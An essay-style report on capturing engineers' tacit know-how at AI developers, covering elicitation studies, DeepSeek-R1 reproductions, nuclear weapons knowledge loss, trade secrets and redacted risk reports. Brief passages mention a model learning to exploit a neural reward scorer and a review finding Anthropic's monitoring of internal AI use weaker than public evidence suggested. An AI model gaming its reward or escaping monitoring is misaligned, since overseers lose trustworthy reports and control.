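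The team built six scenarios around a mannequin. They wrapped its hands and feet in ice because cold limbs are a sign of poor circulation. They also started the scenarios earlier in the illness than usual, since several children described in the interviews had deteriorated slowly. One scenario looked like simple fluid loss until later signs suggested sepsis, and another involved a heart problem that doctors could easily mistake for sepsis. A scenario about a training run could start hours before the spike and look at first like a hardware fault.

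*Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) includes an annotated case on DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. The case records two approaches that failed early on, and DeepSeek's reason for not using a neural network to score answers, which was that the model might learn to exploit the network. It also compares two ways of improving a 32-billion-parameter model. Training it on R1's answers led to a score of 72.6 per cent on AIME 2024, a school mathematics competition, while giving it large-scale reinforcement learning of its own led to 47.0 per cent. The case draws on DeepSeek's published report, so it includes only the reasons DeepSeek chose to publish. An elicitor who could talk to the engineers would also record what they had expected and who disagreed.

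### A model that looks for the person who knows

Language models could take over some of the elicitor's work, including finding out whom to ask. *Leveraging Large Language Models for Tacit Knowledge Discovery in Organizational Contexts* (Zuin, Mastelini and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent that interviews a company's employees to write a description of one of its data tables. The agent starts with the table's name and columns, and first interviews an employee near the bottom of the hierarchy. After each answer it updates its description, scores it out of 10, lists the gaps and decides whether to continue with that employee or try someone else. If an employee mentions a colleague who may know more, the agent interviews that colleague next.

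The companies and employees were simulated. The researchers used a single model, GPT-4o mini, throughout. They spread facts about the table through each company in the way that an infection spreads, starting from one employee who knew everything. The rate at which an employee passes on a fact falls over time:

β(*t*) = β₀ × e^(−γ*t*),

where β₀ is the starting rate and γ sets how quickly it falls. Some employees therefore knew several facts and others none. The researchers varied the size of the company (20, 75 or 200 people), the levels of hierarchy, the informal contacts, the spread of facts and the number of columns. They ran each of the 288 combinations three times, which makes 864 simulations.

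Zuin and colleagues report that the agent achieved "full-knowledge recall" in 94.9 per cent of them, but this means only that the final description mentioned every column, and the agent had the column names from the start. An automated judge that compared the descriptions with the originals gave them 4.37 out of 5 for faithfulness but only 2.65 for coherence. The agent's own scores averaged 7.43 out of 10, and dropped to 6.75 when it could see the true description. A model that decides when an interview is complete may therefore stop too soon.

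The agent was better at navigating the companies. In those with 200 employees, it reached the one person who knew everything only 14 per cent of the time, but the quality of its descriptions hardly depended on this. It pieced the facts together from other people, which took about 36 contacts per table.

None of this knowledge was hard to put into words, since the simulated employees had the facts in writing before the interview. The study is therefore relevant mainly to what Collins calls relational knowledge, which people could share if someone asked the right question. A developer has plenty of this knowledge, such as who chose step 196,000 and who was in the room. Real engineers, however, forget, protect their work and misunderstand questions. The researchers' company, Kunumi, has begun trying the agent on its own staff and reports better documentation, but gives no figures.

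### A model that watches instead of asking

In *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves*, Cho, Funk and colleagues (2026) used GPT-4o instead of interviews to work out how experts think and write it down as steps. They gave the model 320 excerpts from maths lessons with children in the first five years of school. Each excerpt ended with a child's mistake, a novice tutor's reply and the reply an expert would have given.

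The researchers compared the result with a guide from an earlier study that used cognitive task analysis to interview four expert tutors. That guide lists options for each of three steps: inferring the type of error, choosing a strategy and identifying the intention behind it. GPT-4o produced eight direct instructions, such as acknowledging the child's effort and encouraging another attempt.

Next, 456 people with no experience of tutoring maths each replied to five mistakes, using one of four guides or no guide. GPT-4o scored every reply out of 10 for usefulness and for caring. The table shows how far the novices' average fell below the experts' average for the same mistakes.

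| Guide | Shortfall in points |
|---|---|
| None | 0.84 |
| GPT-4o's, written without seeing any lessons | 0.48 |
| GPT-4o's, from the lessons but limited to three steps | 0.46 |
| The experts' own, from interviews | 0.43 |
| GPT-4o's, from the lessons, with no limit | −0.09 |

Novices with the last guide scored slightly higher than the experts, but the 95 per cent confidence interval for the difference runs from −0.78 to 0.61, so they could be a little better or worse than the experts. They also scored 0.52 points higher than novices with the experts' own guide, a difference that is unlikely to be due to chance.

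The paper's title claims more than this. Most of that lead was in caring, and the difference in usefulness could easily be due to chance. GPT-4o's guide has tutors begin by acknowledging the child's effort, and about 60 per cent of the replies opened with something like "Great job". The experts' guide lists encouragement as only one of about ten options. So the experiment may have compared clear instructions with a list of options as much as it compared watching experts with interviewing them. In a separate test where GPT-4o wrote the replies, general tips from two colleges' teaching pages did about as well overall as the guide from the lessons, though they produced less useful replies.

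GPT-4o also graded replies that followed its own guide. Cho and colleagues checked its grades with a model from another company, which gave similar results. They also checked them with eight experienced tutors, who agreed with GPT-4o well on caring and moderately on usefulness. But no child saw the novices' replies, so we don't know whether any child would have learned more.

A developer could try this on its run logs, since a model can read about every rollback the team has made. It would need more than a few rollbacks, because guides that GPT-4o wrote from one to three lessons gave poor and unstable results. The lessons also included a novice's and an expert's response to the same problem, which logs lack. The developer could collect both responses by showing an old spike to a new engineer and an experienced one and recording what each would do.

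### Is it the expert's real reason?

Cho and colleagues did not ask the experts whether the eight steps matched their thinking. A tutor who writes "Great try!" may have considered the child's confidence, or may write it out of habit. A novice can benefit either way, but a regulator who wants to know why a company released a model needs the real reason, because a false one is a poor guide to what the company will do next time.

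Changing one cue at a time tests an expert's stated reason better than asking her about it, since people readily accept a plausible reason for their own behaviour. Suppose an engineer says she rolls back further when the gradient norm stays high. The elicitor can show her pairs of training curves that differ only in the gradient norm and ask how far she would roll back in each case. If she gives the same answer for both curves in each pair, the gradient norm is probably not her reason.

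The elicitor can also use old incidents to compare rival explanations of what the engineer did. If one rule depends on the gradient norm and another on how long the spike lasted, the elicitor can look for incidents where the two rules would lead to different actions and see which one matches hers. A rule that repeatedly matches is at least a good predictor of her behaviour, and the elicitor probably can't get any closer to her reasons.

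### Four tests, from weak to strong

| Test | What a pass shows | What may still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The expert agrees with the record | The expert sees no mistakes in it | The expert may have accepted an invented reason |
| A peer understands it | The wording is clear to someone with similar experience | The peer may have filled the gaps |
| A novice decides better with it | The record improves decisions, at least in the test | The test may not resemble the job |
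| An outsider gets the same result | The record helps someone do the work elsewhere | The outsider may have worked out the missing parts |

The trial of CraftLink, which used a multimodal model to draft its graphs, reached the second test. The tutoring study reached the third, using a model's scores as a proxy for children's learning.

The sepsis training has outcomes from a real hospital, but they are weaker than they first appear. A study done before the training began tested the scenarios, not whether anyone learned from them. In it, 18 doctors each worked through three scenarios with sepsis and one without. They recognised sepsis in 19 of the 54 sepsis simulations, so the scenarios were hard enough. The odds of recognising it were 2.6 times higher for experts than for novices. Militello takes this as evidence that experience helped, but the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 0.5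 to 13.8, which includes 1, meaning no difference. Recognition was more clearly linked to how well the doctors managed the early stages overall (an odds ratio of 4.1, with an interval from 1.7 to 10.0).

The hospital then based a three-year course for trainee doctors on the scenarios, and by late 2022 it ran 45 two-hour sessions a year. Teaching staff reported that the trainees had become better at recognising sepsis. Later, staff missed a series of cases in units that the trainees don't cover and the training hadn't reached. Militello calls this a natural experiment, but those units had different staff and probably different patients, and the report gives no rates of missed cases for either group of units. It also credits the training with better patient outcomes but gives no figures. The hospital clearly values the training, and the teachers may well be right that it helps, but nobody compared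 trained doctors with untrained ones.

A comparison can also fail because the test is too easy. Militello later helped to evaluate an app that teaches people to correct badly applied tourniquets. Factual questions, flashcards of correct and incorrect tourniquets, and problems set in new situations all separated skilled people from novices. But a practical test on mannequins used only two tourniquets and an obvious error, and nearly everyone got it right, with or without the training. A test for engineers that used a loss jumping from 0.9 to 18 would also be too easy.

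To test a rollback guide, a developer could give it to half of a group of new engineers and give the other half the usual documentation. Both halves would then decide what to do in the same ten or so past incidents, including some where the right choice was to wait. Experienced engineers would score the answers without knowing who had the guide.

### Rebuilding DeepSeek-R1

AI researchers often attempt the fourth test. DeepSeek posted its paper, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), on 22 January 2025 and released the model's weights, but not its training code or data. Six days later, Hugging Face announced *Open-R1*, an attempt to rebuild the missing parts. The announcement listed questions the paper had left unanswered, including how DeepSeek had assembled its data and which settings worked best.

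Hugging Face's *Open R1* (2025) lays out a three-step plan to train smaller models on R1's answers, then repeat DeepSeek's reinforcement learning, and finally take an untuned model through the whole process. By 26 May 2025, the team had marked only the first step as complete.

Even that took a good deal of work. DeepSeek had not released the answers it used, so Hugging Face had R1 write 800,000 solutions to 400,000 maths problems on 512 chips, and kept the 220,000 problems with a correct solution. When Hugging Face moved on to programming, it had to work out several more details:

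- Packing, which joins examples together to fill blocks of a fixed size, is a common way to save computing. With packing, the model could barely solve any of the test problems, possibly because long answers ended up in different blocks from their questions.
- The learning rate that usually suited these models was too low. Each doubling added almost 10 points on a coding benchmark.
- The model reasoned at length about programming but not about other subjects, unless the software began each answer with a marker that opens the reasoning. DeepSeek does this with its own small models.
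- The public tests for checking programs were too easy. Hugging Face took seven of R1's programs that had passed them and submitted these to the contest website, where all seven failed the full tests.

DeepSeek later published many of its settings in a supplement to its Nature paper, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (2025). Readers can check some of Hugging Face's choices for its 7-billion-parameter model against them.

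| Detail | Hugging Face | DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|
| Peak learning rate | 0.00004 | 0.00008 |
| Training examples | 350,000 | 800,000 |
| Passes through the data | 5 | 2 to 3 |
| Answers sampled per question on AIME 2024 | 64 | 64 |
| The same on MATH-500 | 4 | 16 |
| The same on GPQA Diamond, a science test | 8 | 64 |
| The same on LiveCodeBench, a coding test | 16 | 8 |

Despite these differences, Hugging Face's model scored 52.7 on AIME 2024, compared with 51.3 for DeepSeek's. It was slightly ahead on the science and coding tests but behind on MATH-500, where it scored 89.0 to DeepSeek's 93.5. An outsider can therefore get much the same result without recovering the expert's method. Hugging Face also had R1 itself to learn from, so its success is only weak evidence that the paper was complete.

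*DAPO* (2025), by researchers at ByteDance, Tsinghua University and the University of Hong Kong, is a harder test of the paper. The team trained a 32-billion-parameter model with GRPO, DeepSeek's published reinforcement learning algorithm, and the model scored 30 on AIME 2024. DeepSeek had reported 47 for the same base model.

In GRPO, the model answers each question several times and learns from the answers that beat the group's average. The advantage of answer *i* is

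*A*ᵢ = (*r*ᵢ − mean(*r*)) / std(*r*),

where *r*ᵢ is its reward, and the mean and standard deviation are those of the group. Suppose the model answers a question 16 times, gets it right four times, and receives 1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one. The mean is −0.5 and the standard deviation about 0.87, so each right answer has an advantage of about 1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. But if all 16 are right, every reward equals the mean and the model learns nothing from the question. As the model improves, this happens more often.

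The DAPO team made five changes, adding each to the ones before. Ignoring answers that the length limit had cut off raised the score from 30 to 36. Letting unlikely words gain probability faster raised it to 38, adding a graduated penalty for very long answers raised it to 41, and weighting every token equally raised it to 42. Replacing the questions that the model always got right or always got wrong raised it to 50, in half as many training steps as DeepSeek had used. This last change might have added less if the team had made it first.

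*DAPO* suggests that DeepSeek's paper may have left out critical details, and DeepSeek's supplement contains at least one that is relevant to the same problem. GRPO penalises a model for moving too far from a reference copy of itself, which can hold back a long run. DeepSeek replaced the reference copy with the latest model every 400 steps, whereas the DAPO team removed the penalty. So the five changes are not simply DeepSeek's missing details, and some may be inventions.

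*100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a survey of attempts to reproduce the model, reports that other groups also achieved comparable performance with similar methods and open data. But according to *OpenThoughts* (2026), the best recipe for training a reasoning model is still an open question because the leading developers often don't disclose their data.

A developer that tests its own records this way should ask the outsiders to note every point where the instructions didn't tell them what to do, and what they did next. The score alone would not have shown that packing was a problem.

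### When an entry expires

A crocheter can still use a magic circle she learned 40 years ago, but some of DAPO's advice needed revising within about a month. Like GRPO, DAPO doesn't use a value model, a second network that predicts how much reward an unfinished answer will earn. In April 2025, *VAPO* brought the value model back and outperformed DAPO. DAPO's five changes may still have been improvements, but it was no longer safe to advise leaving out the value model.

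Records of failure can go out of date too. In one of DeepSeek's experiments, PPO, an older algorithm that uses a value model, did considerably worse than GRPO with one setting at its usual 0.95, but nearly caught up at 1.0. An engineer who had tried only the usual setting might have written that PPO doesn't work. When Cho and colleagues repeated part of their study with Claude 3 Haiku, a model from March 2024, the experts' own guide beat every guide the model wrote. A company that had tried the method then could reasonably have dismissed it, but would have been wrong by late 2025, when two newer Claude models gave the opposite result.

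Each entry in a record should therefore include its date, the conditions in which it held and a sign that would suggest it has expired. The signs in this table are untested suggestions.

| Entry | Date and conditions | Sign that it may have expired |
|---|---|---|
| Don't pack training examples | March 2025, for models with 7 and 32 billion parameters learning from long reasoning | The packing software keeps each example whole, or most examples are short |
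| Remove the penalty for moving away from the reference model | March 2025, for long reasoning about maths problems with checkable answers | The rewards now depend on taste, or the model loses abilities it had before |
| PPO does worse than GRPO | 2025, for one model on maths problems, with the setting at 0.95 | Someone gets a good result with another value |
| Restart if ten losses in a row exceed 0.97 and the highest exceeds 1.2 | 2026, for the first phase of K2-Horizon's largest model | The usual loss comes close to 0.97 |

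A rule needs conditions because it can be too broad even when it is first written. DeepSeek packed examples during its own reinforcement learning, using a method that fits them into blocks by length, so "Never pack reasoning data" would have been wrong even in March 2025. The problem was probably packing that splits an answer from its question.

Software can detect some of these signs, such as a change in the usual loss, and warn engineers before they rely on an old rule. Others require a person to retest the entry, and a good time to do that is when work on a new model starts. Entries that fail should be archived with the date they failed, because a regulator who asks about a decision made in March will need the rule engineers were following then, even if it is now known to be wrong.

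## Recording know-how that has to stay secret

A rival developer would want to read a record of dated decisions, the reasons for them and failed attempts. The craft studies hardly faced this problem because most of the makers were happy to share their techniques, though the Sheffield knife maker kept his "little trick" off camera.

AI developers keep know-how secret for commercial reasons and for security. A good learning rate saves a rival money, but only until the rival finds one for itself, which may take a few months. Knowing which warnings staff tend to dismiss in a monitoring system could help an attacker for as long as the system is in use. Waiting a year before publishing might therefore be enough for the learning rate but not for the warnings.

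The closest precedent is nuclear weapon design, which social scientists have managed to study despite the secrecy.

### Talking to bomb designers about judgement

*Knowing Machines* (MacKenzie, 1996) reprints a 1995 study by MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi. They interviewed nearly fifty current and retired staff of nuclear weapons laboratories, including weapon designers and specialists in computer simulation. Neither researcher had a security clearance or asked for one. They asked how designers work and what kinds of knowledge they use, and avoided the features of particular weapons.

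This was enough for a detailed account. Designers rely on simulation programs of 100,000 to a million lines, which they call codes. The physics behind the codes is well established, but the codes are approximations. One interviewee estimated that they explain at best 95 per cent of what happens, and sometimes only 50. Designers adjusted the codes to fit earlier nuclear tests, and considered a prediction "pretty good" if it came within 25 per cent of the energy the explosion released. Sometimes a code gave the right answer and nobody knew why.

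Designers made up the difference with intuitive judgement about which parts of a code to trust and whether an ageing component or a change in production would matter. A new designer needed about five years to become useful and perhaps ten to be fully trained, mostly by working with senior colleagues. One interviewee thought the United States had about fifty good designers in the late 1980s. Another had tried and failed to put all this knowledge into a classified textbook, and explained, "It's too dynamic." Secrecy can't explain that failure, since a classified textbook could include the secrets.

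An interviewer at an AI developer could ask similar questions, such as "How do you decide whether a result from a small model will hold in a large one?" An engineer could give a useful answer without mentioning the size of either model. But the interviewer would lose the details of a real incident, which the critical decision method needs. MacKenzie and Spinardi learned that designers have judgement and roughly what it is about, but not enough for anyone else to exercise it.

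They also had to consider why the designers might exaggerate. Some of the testimony was part of a campaign against a ban on nuclear testing, and the designers were a small elite whose jobs were at risk, so they had reason to stress how irreplaceable they were. Most had also worked on sophisticated weapons, and simpler ones leave more room for error. So MacKenzie and Spinardi compared the interviews with published history. The physicist Klaus Fuchs had given the Soviet Union a detailed diagram and description of the first American bomb. The Soviet team tried to copy it and still took four years, slightly longer than the original project. Its leader, Yuli Khariton, said that his scientists had to repeat all the calculations and experiments.

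Other countries' first nuclear tests seem to have succeeded, mostly without help from people who had built a bomb before, and the paper acknowledges that this counts against a strong version of its argument. A leaked training record would probably be worth more to a rival than Fuchs's diagram was to Khariton, because the Soviet Union had to build an atomic industry first, whereas a rival AI developer already has the chips and engineers with similar experience.

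### After the tests stopped

MacKenzie and Spinardi concluded that if people stopped designing and testing nuclear weapons for long enough, perhaps two generations, the tacit knowledge might disappear, and anyone who wanted the weapons back would have to partly reinvent them. The United States stopped testing in 1992, which gave later researchers a chance to see what happens to such knowledge.

Benjamin Sims, a sociologist at Los Alamos, and Christopher Henke replied in a 2012 article. They described the end of testing as damaging the weapons' credibility, which the laboratories then repaired. The laboratories based their confidence on simulation and laboratory experiments instead of full tests, and presented this as better science. On this account, the experts' knowledge changed to suit the new conditions, so counting retired designers overstates the loss of knowledge.

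*TRUTH is Generated HERE* (2006), based on an anthropologist's six years of observation at Los Alamos, comes to a similar view. The anthropologist arrived in 1997 to study how the laboratory talked about diversity, and kept hearing weapons staff joke that they were relics and dinosaurs. One senior engineer, whose office was filled with souvenirs of nuclear tests, doubted that younger colleagues could carry out a test if asked. He wanted to know "how do you save a dying culture?" Yet the laboratories kept certifying the weapons every year, and nobody had openly challenged the deterrent. The anthropologist argues that a shared identity and a belief in deterrence held the community together while its methods changed.

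Both replies show that confidence survived, but without a full test, nobody can be sure that today's designers judge as well as their predecessors did. The replies also come from people with ties to the laboratories. Sims worked at Los Alamos, and *TRUTH is Generated HERE* was published as a report by Sandia, another weapons laboratory. Those ties may have made them more sympathetic, but they might not have been let in otherwise. An outsider limited to a list of approved questions would not have heard the jokes about dinosaurs.

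AI developers often train new models, so they would soon notice if they lost the skill. But skills for rare emergencies, such as withdrawing a widely used model within hours, could fade without anyone noticing.

### Fogbank

Secret know-how is harder to recover once it is forgotten, because there are fewer people to ask. When the US government lost the recipe for Fogbank, a classified material in the submarine-launched W76 warhead, it could ask very few people for help.

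The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, describes the case in *Nuclear Weapons* (2009). In 2000, the National Nuclear Security Administration, which looks after the warheads, began a programme to extend the W76's life and needed new Fogbank. A plant in Tennessee had made the material in the 1980s but kept few records of the process. Almost all the staff who knew how to make it had retired or left, and the agency had dismantled the production buildings, except for a small pilot plant.

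The agency recognised the danger from the start. It planned to open a new plant by March 2005, leaving two years to relearn the process. Meanwhile, staff would practise in the pilot plant and consider a substitute material. The new plant opened about a year late. In March 2007, staff found problems with the final batches, and an emergency effort called "Code Blue" failed to solve them in time. The first refurbished warhead, due in September 2007, was finished a year later.

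Los Alamos explained the technical cause in its *Nuclear Weapons Journal* in 2009. One ingredient had always contained an impurity that was essential to Fogbank, until a modern cleaning process removed it. The original workers hadn't known the impurity was essential, and their specification set a maximum for it but no minimum.

Even a perfect interview with those workers would not have revealed that the impurity was useful, because they would have described it, if they mentioned it at all, as something to keep low. Collins's unrecognised knowledge is similar, but a visitor could at least copy what his physicists did. Here the useful step was failing to clean the ingredient thoroughly. A sample of the old ingredient would have been more helpful than anything the workers could say. For a training run, the equivalent is to save the exact software, data order and settings, including those that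 everyone thinks are irrelevant.

GAO puts most of the blame on management. The agency had stopped work at the pilot plant in 2003 to pay for other programmes, and did less there than planned after restarting. It dropped the substitute material early on, partly because it was confident it could make Fogbank again, and returned to it only in 2007. The manager of the W76 programme had no authority over construction of the new plant, and an argument over safety rules held it up. The plant opened late by almost exactly as long as the warhead was delayed.

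The cost supports this view to some extent. Of the $69 million often quoted as the cost of forgetting how to make Fogbank, GAO attributes only $22 million to fixing production. Another $23 million went on the substitute, and $24 million kept the warhead assembly plant on standby. Still, if the knowledge hadn't been lost, the managers would have had much less to mismanage. The agency had also recorded a lesson from an earlier warhead programme, not to assume that "we did it before so we can do it again". It still didn't follow that lesson, which suggests that a good record may not be enough.

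### What an engineer is free to say

Trade secret law restricts an AI engineer much as classification restricts a bomb designer, though it is more open to dispute. In the United States, the Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 protects information that has economic value because others don't know it and can't easily work it out, if the owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret. The owner can sue someone who discloses or uses it without permission. Deliberate theft can also be a crime, punishable by up to ten years in prison. Anyone who discovers the same thing independently may use it.

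A trade secret doesn't have to be written down. Courts have protected information that employees took with them only in memory. According to the official commentary on the Uniform Trade Secrets Act, the model for most state laws, costly research proving that a process does not work can also qualify. An elicitor who asks only about abandoned experiments may therefore still be asking for trade secrets.

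Employees can usually take their general skill and experience to a new job. The rule "If a shallow restart fails, go back further" probably counts as general skill. The exact loss at which a company's monitor restarts a run could be a secret, unless the company publishes it, as the K2 Team did. Most of what an elicitor wants to record falls between these two examples.

Elicitation can also move knowledge across that line. An engineer can take her feel for when a run is in trouble to any job, but once an interview has turned it into a threshold in a dated document, her employer can point to that document if she uses the same threshold at a rival. This gives engineers a good reason to hold back, besides any wish to be hard to replace. A developer could reassure them by agreeing in writing, before the interviews, which kinds of general lesson they may take with them.

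A non-disclosure agreement is a contract to keep information confidential. It often covers more than trade secrets and continues after the engineer leaves. The engineer usually can't waive it, because the promise is to the employer, so an elicitor needs permission from both. The elicitor will probably have to sign an agreement too, and should settle beforehand who keeps the notes and what may be published. Whistleblower laws limit these agreements, and a court may still demand the record.

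Prosecutors and companies have recently gone to court over AI developers' trade secrets. In January 2026, a federal jury in San Francisco convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets. He had copied confidential files about the computing systems Google uses to train AI models. In September 2025, Elon Musk's company xAI sued OpenAI, alleging that OpenAI had hired xAI's staff to obtain xAI's secrets. A judge dismissed the complaint in February 2026 because it did not adequately allege wrongdoing by OpenAI itself, but allowed xAI to file a new version.

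Ding's case was about copied files, and files were also a large part of xAI's allegations. Neither case establishes what happens to an engineer who leaves with good judgement but no files. The cases do suggest that writing that judgement down creates the kind of record that people steal and companies sue over.

### Sharing part of a record

A developer can limit who hears the know-how, how much they hear, or when. The arrangements in this table can be combined.

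| Arrangement | What it protects | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Interviewers from inside the company | Nothing leaves the building | Colleagues share blind spots, and outsiders have to trust the result |
| Outsiders with approved access | The company can check what they publish | It takes a lot of staff time, and the public can't check the evidence |
| Versions for different readers | Each group sees only what it needs | Someone has to keep the versions consistent |
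| Delayed release | Rivals get the know-how after it has lost most of its value | It comes too late for an evaluator, and some of it will be out of date |
| The form of a decision without its parameters | Exact settings and thresholds | Readers can't test the record or use it to do the work |

Having engineers interview one another is the cheapest of these options. It works well for a recipe meant for new staff, who will sign the same confidentiality agreements anyway. A regulator will want the interviews done by someone less dependent on the company.

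METR recently tried the second arrangement at Anthropic. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR's staff worked there from 12 August to 29 October 2026 to assess how much AI was speeding up the company's research. The work took the equivalent of two and a half full-time people and drew on about fifteen interviews and internal data on computing, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment, which protects its independence but means somebody else has to fund the work. A study of how engineers make decisions would need longer interviews, though perhaps less data.

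Delaying publication suits researchers best. DeepSeek's training settings, for example, were still useful for comparison when they came out about eight months after R1. The length of the delay should depend on the entry. A developer could publish an abandoned experiment once nobody uses the method, and keep a weakness in its monitoring private until it fixes the problem.

GAO's audit is a good example of leaving out the parameters. It summarises a classified report from two months earlier, and the auditors worked with the agencies to decide what they could publish. The public version describes Fogbank only as an essential material that is hard to make. It keeps the dates, costs, options and decisions, so a reader can judge how well the managers did without learning more about the material. This works because the audit was about management, but the public version wouldn't help someone trying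 to make Fogbank.

### One log entry at three levels

The invented rollback from the interview chapter can show what each version loses. Suppose the engineer also lowered the learning rate from 0.00030 to 0.00024 without anyone else's approval.

| Reader | The entry |
|---|---|
| Engineers on the team | 01:50: loss spike at step 61,340. Restarted from 61,000 under the rule; spiked again at 61,250. The gradient norm had stopped settling near 59,000. At 03:35 went back to 58,500 and cut the learning rate from 0.00030 to 0.00024. Recovered. The last 500 steps back were a guess. |
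| An evaluator or regulator with approved access | The restart required by the rule failed. After 40 minutes, the engineer on call went back about eight times as far, because the gradient norm had looked unusual before the spike. She also lowered the learning rate. Nobody else approved this. The run recovered, and the exact restart point was partly a guess. |
| The public | A standard restart failed. The engineer on call went back further than the rule required, to before a warning sign, and changed one setting. The run recovered. The choice of restart point was partly a guess. |

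The middle version removes the step numbers and learning rates but keeps everything a regulator needs to ask whether one person should be able to do this alone at night. It may still reveal too much to share with an outside researcher, because the gradient norm could be the most valuable part of the entry. A rival can find its own learning rate by trial and error more easily than it can discover which cue to watch.

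The public version leaves out the cue, the delay and the missing approval. Only the cue would help a rival. The delay and the missing approval might embarrass the developer, and someone could easily cut them and cite confidentiality. Whoever prepares the versions should therefore write down a reason for each cut, and somebody outside the team should read the reasons. Every version should keep the admission that the restart point was partly a guess, because it reveals no secrets and helps readers judge how much to trust the rest.

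Entries that are harmless individually can also reveal secrets when read together. A rival would learn little from one public entry about a deep restart, but fifty dated entries might show how long the run lasted, how often it failed and when the team changed its methods. Somebody has to review the collection as well as the individual entries.

### What a public version can hide

Even an honest public version can leave the wrong impression. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) compares Anthropic's argument with what the reviewers could see in an internal version of the company's August report. All three reviewers work with METR. They had no other inside access for this review and call it relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or cut any passage, but made no redactions.

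The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right to rate the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models as low in July 2026. But after seeing examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. The public version of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) has an appendix on how the company monitors its internal use of AI, with a section on important limitations, but someone who read all of it carefully could still have come away with too favourable a view of the monitoring.

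Publishing a decision's form without its parameters has a serious drawback. A general description of a monitoring system could still be published, but particular cases would be the first things removed. Those cases bring out knowledge that experts leave out of their general descriptions.

The public version of a report sometimes leaves out uncertainty that the private version admits. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares what two such versions say about how much AI had accelerated Anthropic's research. In public, the company wrote that the research was significantly faster "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, its central estimate was just below 2. The company thought this was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall." METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators and suggested that "roughly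 two" would have told readers more. Publishing the uncertainty seems unlikely to have helped a rival.

Anthropic made much heavier cuts to the study of its research speed. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could still publish its broadest conclusions. It also had the right to tell readers that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on them. The report includes a table of the important evidence METR could and couldn't discuss.

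That right places little burden on the developer and is worth having in any agreement with an outside elicitor. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covers Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, includes a short statement that nothing else redacted was important to the conclusions, except where the report notes otherwise. Readers who trust METR then don't have to guess which redactions matter.

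A developer could check its own public records in a similar way. One person would read the public version and another the full version, and both would answer the same questions, such as how often engineers depart from the rule and how reliably monitoring catches mistakes. If their answers differ a lot, the public version is misleading, even if every sentence in it is true. The developer could then restore some of the missing detail, or at least warn readers that the full record supports a less favourable answer.

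## Legal risk to people who speak candidly

A baker can safely admit to guessing, but an engineer who tells an interviewer that she had doubts about a model before its release has created evidence. If the model later harms someone, the victim's lawyers could use her words to argue that her employer knew of the danger. Hindsight bias would help their case, because her doubts would look like a clearer warning once the harm had happened.

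The legal risk of speaking candidly is greatest for release decisions, safety tests and warnings that staff dismissed, which are also the subjects regulators most need to understand. Most know-how, such as how far to roll back a training run, carries much less risk.

### How a private interview becomes evidence

In an American civil lawsuit, each side can demand documents that are relevant and proportionate to the dispute. It can also subpoena outsiders, such as the university or consultant who ran an interview. Prosecutors can obtain records through a grand jury, and many agencies and congressional committees also have subpoena powers. A company that expects a lawsuit has to keep the relevant records, so it is usually too late to delete the record of an interview by the time it looks legally risky.

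Courts normally exclude hearsay, which is a statement made outside court and offered to prove that it is true. But a federal rule lets a plaintiff use an employee's statement against her employer if it concerns her job and she made it while she still had that job. Plaintiffs would therefore find a current engineer's recorded doubts easier to use than those of an engineer who left before the interview. They could still call the former engineer as a witness and bring up the recording if her testimony contradicted it.

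Plaintiffs rarely sue an individual engineer, because the company has far more money. She has more reason to worry about her career than about being sued. In a criminal investigation, prosecutors could also use what she had told an interviewer, since the right to remain silent doesn't cover what someone has already said voluntarily.

### What privilege covers

Legal privilege keeps certain communications or records from being demanded as evidence. The main kind covers confidential conversations that a client has with a lawyer to get legal advice. In *Upjohn* (1981), the US Supreme Court held that this includes what ordinary employees tell their company's lawyers. But the privilege belongs to the company, which can later give an engineer's account to prosecutors without her consent. Careful lawyers warn employees about this at the start of an interview.

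Attorney-client privilege protects the conversation but not the facts discussed in it. An engineer who told a lawyer about a worrying test result doesn't have to disclose what she said, but if asked under oath, she has to say whether she saw the result. The later interview also doesn't make her chat messages from the day she saw it privileged. Privilege doesn't cover conversations that further a crime or fraud, and in most US courts a company that shows a privileged record to a regulator loses the privilege against everyone else.

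A separate rule protects material that lawyers or their helpers prepare because they expect a lawsuit. The bank Capital One invoked this rule to protect a report that its lawyers commissioned from the security firm Mandiant after a data breach in 2019. A federal court ordered the bank to give the report to the customers who were suing it, because the bank would have wanted much the same report for business reasons even without a lawsuit. The bank had also shared the report with about fifty employees and four regulators.

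A developer that hopes to protect its know-how interviews by having a lawyer sit in faces a serious problem if the interviews are meant to train new engineers rather than to get legal advice. Most US federal courts have also declined to create a general privilege for honest self-criticism. Protection can be weaker in the EU, whose highest court held in 2010 that privilege in competition investigations doesn't cover communications with a company's in-house lawyers.

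### The Belfast Project

An outside academic can promise confidentiality, but the promise doesn't bind a court. Boston College learned this from the Belfast Project, an oral history of the conflict in Northern Ireland. Between 2001 and 2006, its researchers interviewed 41 people, mostly former members of republican and loyalist paramilitary groups.

According to Chief Judge Lynch (2012), in *In re Request from the United Kingdom*, the college's librarian warned the project's director, the journalist Ed Moloney, before the first interview that he couldn't guarantee the college would be able to refuse a court order. Moloney's contract required him to promise interviewees protection only "to the extent American law allows". The forms that interviewees signed left out those words and promised them "the ultimate power of release" until they died.

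The project also gave each interviewee a code, let only two people see the key to the codes, and locked the recordings in a library room that very few people could enter. These precautions kept out the public, but a court could order the college to open the room.

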